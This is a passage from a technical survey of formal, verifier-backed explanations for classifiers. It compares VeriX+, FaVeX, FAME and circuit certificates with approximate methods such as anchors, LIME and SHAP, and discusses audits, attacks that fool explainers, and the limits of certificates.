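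A single verifier call can take exponentially long in the worst case, so verifiers run with a time limit. If the time runs out, we keep the feature fixed. The certificate is still exact, because we free a feature only after a proof, but it may contain unnecessary features. The same is true if we stop the whole procedure early, since every untested feature stays fixed.

### How a verifier reaches an answer

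A neural network classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. The verifier calculates bounds on these scores that hold for all completions.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with three features between 0 and 1. For the instance (0, 1, 1), class 1 scores 15 and class 2 scores 46, so the output is class 2. If we fix features 2 and 3 and let feature 1 vary, the network's three inner neurons have values of 3 to 5, 3 to 5 and 6 to 7. The score of class 1 is twice the first value plus the other two, so it lies between 15 and 22. The same calculation puts class 2 between 46 and 55. The ranges don't overlap, so features 2 and 3 are a certificate.

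Such bounds are quick to compute but often too loose. The two ranges may overlap even though class 1 never wins on any single completion. The verifier then has to split the problem into cases. Most of the networks in this section use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The verifier picks a neuron whose input could be positive or not and bounds the scores separately for each case. If that isn't enough, it splits on another neuron. Each split can double the number of cases, which is why large networks are hard to verify.

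Meanwhile, the verifier searches for an exception by changing the free features to reduce the winning class's lead as much as possible. If it finds one, the certificate is not errorless, and no further splitting is needed.

### VeriX and its successor

*VeriX* (2022) used the trimming procedure to explain image classifiers. Like the other image methods described here, it produces distance-restricted certificates, which hold only if each free pixel stays close to its original brightness. It first tries to free the pixels that affect the output least, because the verifier is most likely to confirm that those can be freed.

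*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced VeriX+, the successor to VeriX, which tries to free many pixels at once. If the verifier proves that half of the pixels can vary together, one call replaces hundreds. If it can't, VeriX+ splits that half in two and tries again. This gives the same certificate as testing the pixels one by one in the same order, provided that the verifier reaches a result on every call.

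VeriX+ also chooses a better order, based on how far changing each pixel could lower the score of the winning class. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) compared the two orders on a traffic-sign classifier with only 20 ReLU neurons. The certificates averaged 737 pixels with the VeriX order and 357 with the VeriX+ order.

Both methods give certificates that are exact within the chosen distance. They also guarantee a minimal certificate if the verifier never runs out of time, but De Palma and colleagues report that earlier work achieved this only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLU neurons.

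### Explaining a smaller network first

Bassan and colleagues save time by running the verifier on a smaller version of the network. They merge neurons that behave similarly and widen the bounds enough to cover any error the merging introduces. A proof for the smaller network therefore also holds for the original.

In the example with three features, we can merge the three inner neurons by giving each the combined range of 3 to 7. With features 2 and 3 fixed, class 1 then scores 12 to 28 and class 2 scores 31 to 59. The ranges still don't overlap, so the smaller network is enough to prove that these two features are a certificate.

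Feature 3 alone is a certificate, but the merged network is too coarse to prove it. The next table shows the bounds when only feature 3 is fixed.

| Neurons merged | Class 1 | Class 2 | Proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | No, the ranges overlap |
| Only the first two | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | Yes |

When a proof fails, the method looks for a counterexample in the smaller network and tries it on the original. If it changes the original's output too, the feature has to stay fixed. If not, the merging may have caused the failure, so the method splits up some of the merged neurons and tries again. It starts with 10% of the neurons and adds another 10% each time, up to the full network if necessary.

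Given enough time, this produces the same certificate as ordinary trimming, so the certificate is still exact and minimal. The proof of minimality assumes that the verifier can settle every question about the full network. Bassan and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, on the GTSRB traffic signs, and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of animals and vehicles. The MNIST network had 1,400 inner neurons. The first two columns give the average time to finish. The last two give the average number of fixed pixels when both methods were stopped after 100 seconds for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for GTSRB.

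| Dataset | Time: trimming | Time: smaller networks | Pixels: trimming | Pixels: smaller networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

The method cuts the time by 36% to 56%, which is useful but doesn't make much larger networks feasible. The region was also tiny. Brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by at most 0.01 for digits and traffic signs, and by at most 0.001 for CIFAR-10 because that network was not very robust.

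Even in such small regions, most anchors had exceptions. Only 25% of the anchors for digits, 17% for traffic signs and 3% for CIFAR-10 were errorless. The anchor method allows exceptions, so these anchors didn't fail by its standard, but they are rarely errorless by chance.

### Finding exceptions faster

To show that a certificate is minimal, we need an exception for every feature in it. De Palma and colleagues therefore concentrate on finding exceptions quickly. Their algorithm, FaVeX, makes three main changes:

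- **Starting from the last search.** After a failed search, FaVeX keeps the input that came closest to changing the output. When it tries to free the next pixel, it starts from that input and varies only the new pixel.
- **Reusing cases.** Consecutive questions differ by only one or a few pixels, so FaVeX starts with the same split into cases that it used for the last one.
- **Giving up on batches.** It tries to free many pixels at once, like VeriX+, but switches to single pixels after the first one that it can't free.

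On a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLU neurons, the search method of VeriX+ took an average of 477 seconds per image. Reusing cases reduced this to 275 seconds, the new search for exceptions reduced it to 55, and switching to single pixels reduced it to 30. The average length of the certificates stayed the same.

The largest network, with about 230,000 ReLU neurons and 17.2 million parameters, was much harder. Its developers had trained it to be robust, which makes proofs easier, but with 60 seconds per question, the standard procedure still took four hours per digit and fixed 452 of the 784 pixels. It found no exceptions, so it fixed every one of these pixels because the verifier couldn't decide. On CIFAR-10, it took seven hours per image and fixed 731 of 1,024 pixels, again without finding any exceptions.

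De Palma and colleagues therefore propose keeping undecided pixels in the certificate but letting them vary in all later tests. Exceptions are easier to find when more pixels can change. For the same three digits, this took 74 minutes per image and fixed 457 pixels. The verifier found exceptions for 207 of them and couldn't decide about the rest. On one digit, the pixels with exceptions suggested a recognisable way of changing it into another digit, but the full certificate covered too much of the image to be informative.

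These exceptions don't show that the certificate needs the pixel, though, because they may also change undecided pixels, which the certificate fixes. In a nine-feature example from the paper, standard trimming returns {6, 7, 9} and the new procedure returns {6, 7, 8, 9}. The longer set is exact, but the verifier has already proved that feature 8 can be free if the other three are fixed. The set therefore doesn't meet the paper's own definition, which requires that the verifier can't free any further feature. A final round of standard trimming would remove feature 8.

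The next table shows how the cost grows on MNIST. The two larger networks use the new treatment of undecided pixels.

| ReLU neurons | Images tested | Allowed change per pixel | Pixels fixed (of 784) | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 s |
| 100 | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 s |
| 24,600 | 10 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 min |
| 230,000 | 3 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 min |

The allowed change also grows from row to row, so the networks' size explains only part of the increase in length.

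### Freeing many pixels with one calculation

The results of all these methods still depend on the order in which they test the pixels. We can't avoid this by testing each pixel separately and freeing all those that pass. In the loan example, the applicant with all four features would still be approved after losing either the high income or the job, but not after losing both.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) solves this with bounds that can be added across pixels. For each rival class, a quick calculation gives a limit on how much of the winning class's lead we can safely lose, and the most that freeing each pixel could take from that lead. We can safely free any group of pixels whose combined maximum loss stays within the limit for every rival class.

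In the paper's example, the output has two rival classes with budgets of 10 and 20.

| Pixel | Cost for rival 1 (budget 10) | Cost for rival 2 (budget 20) | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| B | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| C | 3 | 3 | 30% |

The method frees the pixel with the smallest share first, which is C, and then A. Freeing both gives totals of 5 and 11. Freeing B as well would raise the first total to 12, which is over the limit, so B stays fixed. With only one rival class, the method is the same as sorting the features of a linear classifier. With several, finding the largest group that can be freed within the limits is NP-hard, but in a single round on four small networks, the quick method came within nine pixels of the best group on average.

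The bounds on the pixels' effects depend on how many pixels can vary. If all of them can, the bounds are so loose that FAME may be unable to free any. FAME therefore calculates the bounds for inputs in which at most m pixels change, frees up to m pixels, and recalculates. Pixels that could not be freed in one round may be freed in the next. At the end, FAME tests the remaining pixels individually.

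FAME's certificates are exact within the chosen distance but minimal only relative to the method's bounds. A better verifier might free more pixels, so Boumazouza and colleagues also ran VeriX+ on FAME's certificates. The allowed change was 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 features (14 s) | 225 (9 s) | 224 (14 s) |
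| MNIST, convolutional | 160 (57 s) | 122 (6 s) | 114 (34 s) |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 (56 s) | 333 (5 s) | 333 (9 s) |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 (185 s) | 322 (7 s) | 322 (138 s) |

FAME is faster than VeriX+ on all four networks and gives shorter certificates on three. The exception is the fully connected traffic-sign network, although the paper says that FAME's explanations are consistently smaller. FAME can give shorter certificates than VeriX+ even without guaranteeing minimality, because a minimal certificate can be much longer than the smallest one.

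Boumazouza and colleagues also explained a ResNet, a type of network in which some connections skip layers, on CIFAR-10. They believe nobody had produced formal explanations for such a complex architecture before. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on this network. FAME freed about six of the 1,024 pixels in one round and 476 after repeated rounds, which took 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. Each pixel could change by at most 2/255, or about 0.008.

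The paper also gives a lower figure, 241 freed pixels, for the full method including the individual tests. This is odd because extra tests should only free more pixels, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The average certificate fixes either 54% or 76% of the image, depending on which figure is right.

This ResNet is also small, with at most 2,048 values in any layer. The network with 230,000 ReLU neurons is much larger, but its layers form a simple chain.

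### The gap to deployed models

De Palma and colleagues trained networks with millions of parameters to be easier to verify, but say that even these are small compared with those in many real applications. A language model with seven billion parameters, modest by current standards, has about 400 times as many parameters as their largest network.

Architecture is an obstacle as well as size. Their method assumes ReLU neurons in a simple sequence of layers, while language models also multiply computed values together and use other functions that are harder to bound. Text raises a further problem because words are discrete. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but for a word we would have to decide which replacements count as close. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* discusses an extension to language tasks, but its main experiments, like those of the other papers, use images.

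Faster verifiers will help all these methods, but speed alone won't make the explanations short. A certificate that fixes 457 of 784 pixels may be exact, but a reader learns little from it about why the network classified the image as a 7. Some of those pixels are included only because the verifier's result was inconclusive, and a better verifier could remove them. Others may be necessary, and then the only ways to shorten the explanation are to find a smaller certificate, restrict the region further, or use a different model.

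### Networks that explain themselves

Developers can also make explanation part of training. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) trains networks to output a set of features along with each prediction. The training favours small sets that preserve the prediction when the other features change. The user then gets an explanation immediately, without hundreds of verifier calls.

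However, training can only test a set on some completions. If the network does well on these tests, its explanations probably have few exceptions, but as with any sampling, this doesn't prove that any particular explanation has none.

A verifier could still check the set of features for a given instance, which would take one call instead of one per feature. If the proof succeeds, the set is an errorless certificate, however the network produced it. If the proof fails, we can add features until it succeeds. This wouldn't remove the limit on network size, because even one call can be too slow for a large network.

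The neural additive models discussed earlier are different, because their structure makes it possible to find and prove the smallest certificate.

### Certificates for a network's internal parts

The certificates discussed so far are sets of input features. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how networks compute their outputs, look for a similar set inside the network. This set, called a circuit, consists of neurons or other components that are enough to produce a certain behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers replace the values of all other components, for example with zeros or averages, and check whether the output stays about the same. They usually do this on a sample of inputs.

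Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require the scores from the circuit alone to be within δ of the full network's scores for every input in a region. Here δ limits how far the scores may move, whereas the ε of an ε-error certificate limits how many inputs may be exceptions. If the winning class leads by more than 2δ on every input in the region, the circuit predicts the same class as the full network on all of them.

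To check this, Hadad and colleagues combine the network and the circuit into one larger network that feeds both the same input. They then use a verifier to determine whether the two sets of scores can ever differ by more than δ. They again find a small circuit by trimming, starting with the whole network and removing one component at a time as long as the verifier can prove that the rest is still good enough.

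They compared this with the same search using sampled inputs. The components were neurons for MNIST. For the other datasets, they were filters, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image. TaxiNet contains images taken from an aircraft on the ground.

| Dataset | Size: sampled | Size: proved | Sampled circuits that hold for the whole region | Time: sampled | Time: proved |
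|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 50 min |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 10 min |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 3 min |

Most of the sampled circuits failed somewhere in the region, while the proved circuits never did and were only 2% to 26% larger. The main drawback of exactness here was that the search took thousands of times as long.

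A circuit can also depend on the replacement values. Hadad and colleagues therefore ran a second test that let the other components take any combination of values they would have on some input in a region. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed, depending on the dataset and the replacement. The proved circuits all passed and were about the same size.

Minimality is harder to guarantee for circuits than for input features, because adding a component can make a good circuit worse. Suppose a network outputs the parity of its components' values. One component computes the right answer, and two others are identical, so they cancel out and all three together are a valid circuit. If we remove either of the identical components, the other no longer cancels and the output is wrong. Trimming therefore stops at three components, although the first is enough by itself. The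 same thing happened when we trimmed ε-error certificates.

Hadad and colleagues prove that trimming does give a minimal circuit if the circuit passes both tests at once, the region for the replacement values includes the region for the inputs, and any values that the components can take separately are also possible together. The last condition is very demanding because the values in one layer of an ordinary network determine those in the next, so we can't combine them freely. A search across several layers therefore doesn't meet the condition exactly, and its circuits may contain unnecessary parts. The circuits are still valid throughout the region, because every removal has to pass verification.

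## What can go wrong when an explanation is only approximately right?

When researchers check approximate explanations against a model's full description, they usually find exceptions, often more than the stated tolerance allows. People can also search for exceptions deliberately, and a company can build a model whose exceptions don't show up when someone explains it by sampling.

### What the audits found

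Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) checked explanations of boosted trees in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*. Each tree in such a model adds to the score of one class, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. The researchers trained a model with 50 trees per class on each of five datasets, then used the anchors software and LIME to explain every distinct row. For each explanation, a solver searched for an input that matched the row on the explanation's features but received a different output.

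A much smaller model that sorts animals into seven classes illustrates the problem. For a pit viper, which the model classifies as a reptile, the anchor is "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". The example records the viper as toothless. A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. An errorless certificate for the viper needs six features: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

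The small model uses seven yes/no features, and the anchor fixes only two of them, milk and fins. The other five have 32 combinations, of which only three give the output "reptile". If we count all combinations equally, the anchor is right 9% of the time. The anchors software draws combinations from real animals, and some are more common than others.

The table shows how many explanations had at least one exception. The last column gives the average length after the researchers replaced each faulty anchor with a smallest certificate and removed any unnecessary features from the others.

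| Dataset | Anchors with exceptions | LIME explanations with exceptions | Features: anchor | Features: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Lending | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Re-arrest | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| COMPAS (risk of reoffending) | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 6.3 |

Nearly all anchors were errorless on the lending data, where exact explanations were hardly any longer than the anchors, but almost none were errorless on the German credit data, where exact explanations were nearly three times as long.

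The audit is a harsh test for both methods. Anchors are allowed to have exceptions, and LIME only gives weights to features, without claiming that the top few determine the output. The audit fails an explanation over a single strange completion, so it doesn't show how common exceptions are. But it shows that users can check anchors quickly on models of this size. Checks averaged less than 0.2 seconds on four of the datasets and 1.3 seconds on the German credit data.

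*Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, 2019) measured how common the exceptions are in small binarized neural networks. The weights and internal values of these networks are all 1 or −1, so a logical formula can describe the whole network. An anchor's precision is the number of completions with the same output as the instance, divided by the total number of completions. A program called a model counter can estimate both numbers without listing the completions.

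The evaluation covered 300 anchors per dataset, with the usual threshold of 95%. The anchors software reported an average precision above 99% on all three datasets. The table shows the average difference between the counted and reported precision, first for all completions and then for those that differ from the instance in at most half of the free features.

| Dataset | Gap, all completions | Gap, closer completions |
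|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 34 points | 20 points |
| Re-arrest | 25 points | 21 points |
| Lending | 13 points | 8 points |

On the income data, an anchor that seemed to be right 99% of the time was right only about 65% of the time. The counter's formal guarantee is only that its count will be within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with 80% probability. But in practice its error is typically about 4%, which is too small to explain these gaps.

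A better explanation is that the two programs use different distributions. The counter gives every completion equal weight, while the anchors software fills in the free features from real data. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on held-out data, the anchors were right in at least 93% of the cases they covered. An anchor can be right for most real people and still be wrong for many possible inputs. The distribution may not be the only cause, though, because Izza and colleagues found average precision below 95% on most of their decision trees even when the software sampled uniformly.

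Both audits are from 2019 and covered small models, but Bassan, Elboher and colleagues checked anchors on image networks in 2025 and found that most of them had exceptions too.

### Certificates and adversarial examples

An exception to an explanation is closely related to an adversarial example. A set of features is a flipping set if changing some or all of them, and nothing else, can change the output. Researchers call a minimal flipping set a contrastive explanation because it explains why the classifier didn't give the other output. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that an adversarial example that changes a given number of features corresponds to a flipping set of that size.

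In the loan example, f = N and (I or (E and G)), the applicant with all four features has three minimal flipping sets: {N}, {I, E} and {I, G}. The table shows which features each flipping set shares with the two minimal certificates and with {N, E}, which has exceptions.

| | {N} | {I, E} | {I, G} |
|---|---|---|---|
| {N, I}, errorless | N | I | I |
| {N, E, G}, errorless | N | E | G |
| {N, E}, not errorless | N | E | none |

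An errorless certificate shares at least one feature with every flipping set. If it shared none with some flipping set, we could change that set's features and flip the output while keeping the certificate's features fixed, so the certificate would have an exception.

Conversely, if a set of features is not an errorless certificate, some completion of it has a different output. The features on which this completion differs from the instance form a flipping set that contains none of the features in the explanation. So if an ε-error certificate has even one exception, the output can be changed without changing any of the listed features. For {N, E}, removing the high income and the guarantor changes the output.

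Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that each collection determines the other. The minimal certificates are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every minimal flipping set, and vice versa. Their proof uses Raymond Reiter's 1980s result about diagnosing faulty systems. According to *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, this relation has made possible efficient algorithms for finding and listing certificates. The two-solver method described earlier also relies on it.

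*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* shows that the relation still holds if features may move only a limited distance. A distance-restricted certificate shares at least one feature with every flipping set within that distance, but not necessarily with those beyond it.

An earlier paper, *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019), proves a version that applies to the whole classifier and isn't tied to a particular instance. Every rule that guarantees one output must contradict every rule that guarantees a different output, because otherwise some input would satisfy both. For example, "N and I" guarantees approval and "no I and no G" guarantees denial. These rules contradict each other on I.

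One demonstration used neural networks that distinguish a handwritten 5 from a 6. For one image of a 5, only a patch of 20 black-or-white pixels could vary. The output was 6 when all 20 were white and 5 otherwise. Fixing a single black pixel therefore guaranteed a 5 whatever the other 19 were, so each certificate needed only one pixel, the shortest possible length. The only flipping set contained all 20 pixels, the largest possible size.

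### Rare exceptions and chosen exceptions

Suppose a rule has a 1% error, and a million cases meet its conditions. If the cases follow the distribution used to measure the error, about 10,000 of them get the other output, give or take 200. If somebody chooses the cases, all million may get the other output.

Exceptions to a rule with a 1% error rate are easy to find. Each random completion has a 1% chance of being an exception, so the search takes 100 queries on average. Someone who can inspect the model's internals can search more efficiently, as verifiers do.

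A spam filter might block 99% of messages that contain both the word "prize" and a link to an unknown site. A spammer can keep these two features and vary the rest of the message until one version gets through, then send that version a million times. If the two features were an errorless certificate for "spam", the filter would block every version, and the spammer would have to drop the word or the link.

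The error can also grow without anybody looking for exceptions, because the mix of applicants can change. The loan explanation {N, E} had an error of 5% when 90% of applicants had a high income and half had a guarantor. If a recession reduces the share with a high income to half, the error rises to 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% even though the lender hasn't changed the model, while the certificate {N, I} still has no exceptions.

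### Models built to mislead explainers

A developer can also put the exceptions where an explainer won't detect them. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how to do this for two popular methods. Like LIME, SHAP gives each feature a score, but it uses a formula from game theory to divide the output among the features. Both methods alter the instance in many ways and query the model on the results. These artificial inputs often look different from real data, so a developer can train a model to recognize them.

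The attack combines a biased model f, a harmless model ψ and a detector:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

The classifier makes biased decisions about real people but returns mostly harmless ones to the explainer's queries. In the experiments, the biased model f used only race or gender, and the harmless model ψ used one or two features unrelated to either. The detector that chose between them was a random forest trained on real rows and altered copies of them.

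The next table shows the results when ψ used one feature. An attack succeeded on a case if it moved the explainer's top ranking from race or gender to another feature. Each explainer needed its own attack. The last two columns show how often the combined model made the same decisions as f on real data.

| Dataset | Success: LIME | Success: SHAP | Same decisions: LIME attack | Same decisions: SHAP attack |
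|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

The attack on LIME worked almost perfectly and changed none of the decisions on real data. The attack on SHAP worked less well. The combined model can differ from f on real data only where the detector mistakes that data for artificial inputs, and these mistakes changed up to a quarter of the real decisions. When ψ used two features, the success rate against SHAP also fell, to 67% on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime.

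Slack and colleagues didn't test anchors. Anchors may be harder to fool, because their completions take the free features from real data and so are more realistic. But the same trick could still work, because anchors tolerate exceptions. If 97% of the completions look artificial, a rule can reach a precision of 97% without being right about any real person other than the one whose decision it explains.

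An errorless certificate for the combined model can't hide the bias in this way. Suppose f approves one group and denies the other. If changing an applicant's race leaves an input that still looks real, the output changes, so race alone is a flipping set and every certificate must include it. A certificate can leave out race only if every real-looking input that matches the certificate has the applicant's race, because a real-looking input with the other race would get the other output. To find an errorless certificate, though, an auditor needs access to the combined model, including the detector.

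### Later attacks and defences

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews several other attacks. In "fairwashing", a company explains an unfair model's decisions with a second model that closely imitates it but appears fair. In an attack from 2025, the auditor and the people affected by a decision see explanations based on different samples of nearby inputs. The review also reports a 2023 result that detecting fairwashing is NP-hard under certain assumptions, so an efficient general test is unlikely to exist.

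Other attacks leave the model's inputs alone and reassign its scores among the people it ranks. *The Unseen Hand* (2026) describes a proof that exact Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates, can't detect this reassignment. But in experiments, practical SHAP programs detected it to varying degrees, which suggests that an approximation can occasionally reveal more than the quantity it approximates. The paper also proposes a new attack that makes the reassignment random.

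Defences exist, but the evidence for them is weaker. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the original attack on the COMPAS data and got nearly identical results. They then multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, since the two methods fail at different levels of detector accuracy. LIME withstands a mediocre detector but fails abruptly against a good one, while SHAP starts to fail at a lower accuracy and does so more gradually.

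The combined score identified the bias more reliably than either method alone across a wide range of detectors. However, Chauhan and colleagues tested it only against detectors built for LIME or SHAP. They acknowledge that their results are limited because an attacker who knew about the combination could train a detector for it.

A more fundamental defence is to generate artificial inputs that look real. The attack depends on telling artificial inputs from real ones, and Slack and colleagues found that it failed when its detector couldn't.

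### When a small error is acceptable

One reason to tolerate exceptions is that we may not care what a model does on inputs that are very unlikely or impossible, as Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck argue in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021). An errorless certificate has to cover these inputs too, unless we exclude them with constraints, and covering them often makes the certificate long. *Hard to Explain* (2024) similarly warns that explanations based on counting completions can mislead people if the count includes inputs outside the data distribution.

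Wang and colleagues first learn the distribution of the data with a probabilistic circuit, a type of model that can compute many probabilities exactly and quickly. They then look for the set of at most k features that gives the highest expected prediction, which is the classifier's average score over all possible values of the other features, weighted by how likely those values are.

They use the average score because the precision itself is hard to compute, even for naive Bayes classifiers. But a high average score also guarantees a certain precision. Suppose the model approves when its score is at least T, and no completion can score above U. If a fraction p of the completions are approved, they score at most U, and the rest score below T. The average is therefore at most pU + (1 − p)T, which gives

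precision ≥ (average score − T) / (U − T)

With T = 0.5, U = 1 and an average score of 0.9, at least 80% of the completions are approved. The average score also distinguishes a model that barely approves most completions from one that approves them with high confidence, which neither an errorless nor an ε-error certificate does.

Wang and colleagues report that their explanations had more accurate guarantees than anchors and were simpler than exact explanations. The guarantees depend on a distribution learned from data, so they can fail if new cases differ from that data.

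For many everyday uses, the risk that an explanation is occasionally wrong is acceptable. Suppose software sorts customer messages into urgent and normal, and an employee wants to know roughly how it decides. When a message meets the two conditions of a simple rule, the rule predicts the software's choice correctly 98% of the time. If 1,000 messages a day meet the conditions, about 20 go to the other queue, where they wait a little longer or get attention sooner than necessary, so nobody gains much by looking for the exceptions.

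An errorless rule might need nine conditions. If each condition holds for half of all messages, independently of the others, the short rule covers a quarter of them and the long one covers one in 512. The long rule is always right when it applies, but it gives the employee no information for nearly all messages, so the short rule is more useful here. Blanc and colleagues likewise argue that users should be able to choose how to balance length and precision.

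This argument requires someone to measure the error on the cases where people will use the rule. The explanation software's reported precision is not a safe substitute, as the 34-point gap on the income data shows. The employee's company could measure the error directly from the software's decisions on past messages. If 1,000 random messages that meet the conditions include 20 exceptions, the true error is probably between 1% and 3%.

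There is little direct evidence on which kind of explanation serves readers better. Bassan and colleagues cite several user studies, including the one on anchors, in which explanations made of conditions helped people predict a model's output better than scores for each feature did. But a comparison with feature scores can't show whether the conditions should be exact. A fairer test would give two groups explanations of the same predictions, with one group getting short rules with their error rates and the other getting errorless certificates. It would need to measure both how often people predict the output correctly and how many new cases they can predict at all.

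## What does an errorless certificate still fail to guarantee?

An errorless certificate proves that a model gives the same output on every completion. The output can still be wrong, and other sets of features may explain it equally well. The proof also applies to a mathematical function, which a computer may not reproduce exactly, and the software that generates the proof may have bugs.

### The model can be wrong

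In the loan example, where f = N and (I or (E and G)), a past default alone certifies a denial. Even if the default was a forgotten phone bill from years ago and the applicant would have repaid the loan, the certificate {N} is still exact, because it is defined only in terms of what f outputs.

Explanations with exceptions have the same limit. An anchor with 99% precision may describe a model that is wrong half the time.

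In *Proofs as Explanations*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2025) study certificates that use training examples instead of features to prove that a label is correct. The proof requires the true rule to belong to a known class, such as all linear classifiers. A set of training examples then certifies a label for a new case if every rule in the class that fits the examples gives the case that label.

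Suppose a lender plots past borrowers by income and savings, and assumes that a straight line separates those who repay from those who don't. Three borrowers who repaid form a triangle, and a new applicant lies inside it. Any line that has all three corners on its "repays" side has the whole triangle on that side, including the applicant. The three borrowers therefore prove that the applicant will repay, whichever line is the true one.

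With d features instead of two, the applicant has to lie in the convex hull of the borrowers who repaid, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. There may be thousands of these borrowers, but by Carathéodory's theorem, some d + 1 of them are enough to form a hull that contains the applicant.

The proof assumes that the true rule is in the class. If people in the middle of the triangle tend to default for a reason that no straight line can capture, the same three borrowers still certify that the applicant will repay. The proof also assumes that the training labels are right, or that at most b of them are wrong. For b = 1, two triangles around the applicant are enough if they share no corner, which takes six borrowers instead of three. Any line that puts the applicant on the wrong side misclassifies at least one corner of each triangle, so it makes at least two mistakes,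 but at most one label is wrong. Blum and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, tolerating b wrong labels requires at least b + 1 times as many examples.

These certificates can also be very long. Suppose we know that exactly one of 1,000 components is faulty, and 999 have passed a test. The last one must be faulty, but the proof needs all 999 results, because omitting any one would leave two components that could be the faulty one. A case has no certificate if the fitting rules disagree on it.

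For loans, the first assumption is hard to defend, since one person may repay while another with the same income and savings doesn't. It is more plausible when the features determine the label, such as whether a component meets a specification. A feature certificate doesn't need this assumption, but it also doesn't guarantee that the applicant will repay.

### One reason among many

Suppose a model has 11 yes/no features and outputs 1 if at least six of them are 1. In the instance, all 11 are 1. Any six features are a certificate, and five are never enough because the other six could all be 0. The instance therefore has

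(11 choose 6) = 462

minimal certificates, all of the same length.

Whoever picks one of the 462 certificates can leave out sensitive features. Suppose one feature records whether the applicant lives in a certain neighbourhood. It appears in 252 of the certificates, so a lender who would rather not mention it can choose from the other 210. If five of the features are sensitive, exactly one certificate leaves them all out. That explanation is true, but a reader may conclude that the sensitive features played no part. Every certificate had to include race when changing race alone flipped a model's output, but here no single feature can flip the output, so no particular feature has to appear.

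Allowing an error of up to 5% doesn't reduce the number of shortest explanations. If all inputs are equally likely, fixing five features gives an error of 1/64, or 1.6%, and fixing four gives 6.25%. The shortest explanations therefore have five features, and there are again 462 of them.

One response is to list all the certificates. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, describes how solvers do this using the relation between certificates and flipping sets. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) tested a logic programming method on 20 datasets. The method completed every task on decision trees but struggled to list explanations for random forests. Even when the list is complete, a reader can't do much with 462 explanations, and a majority vote of 101 features has about 2 × 10^29 of them.

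Shorter summaries lose some information. A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one minimal certificate, and necessary if it appears in all of them. In the vote, every feature is relevant and none is necessary. For the loan applicant with all four features, N is necessary and the other three are only relevant.

Another summary gives each feature a score. Marques-Silva describes scores inspired by measures of voting power from the 1950s, in which certificates play the part of winning coalitions. One way to calculate such a score is to add the features in random order and find the probability that a given feature is the one that completes a certificate. In the vote, each feature scores 1/11. For the loan applicant, the scores are:

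| Feature | Score |
|---|---|
| No past default (N) | 7/12 |
| High income (I) | 3/12 |
| Job (E) | 1/12 |
| Guarantor (G) | 1/12 |

This is SHAP's formula applied to a different game. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* criticises the usual application of the formula as provably lacking in rigour, and Marques-Silva attributes the problem to the game SHAP uses rather than the formula. The new scores are easier to interpret, but they still don't show that a job and a guarantor help only together.

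We could also choose the certificate that covers the most inputs. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (2025) shows how to compute it. In the vote, every certificate covers 1/64 of the inputs, so this doesn't narrow the choice, but it can help when features are numerical and a certificate may state a range.

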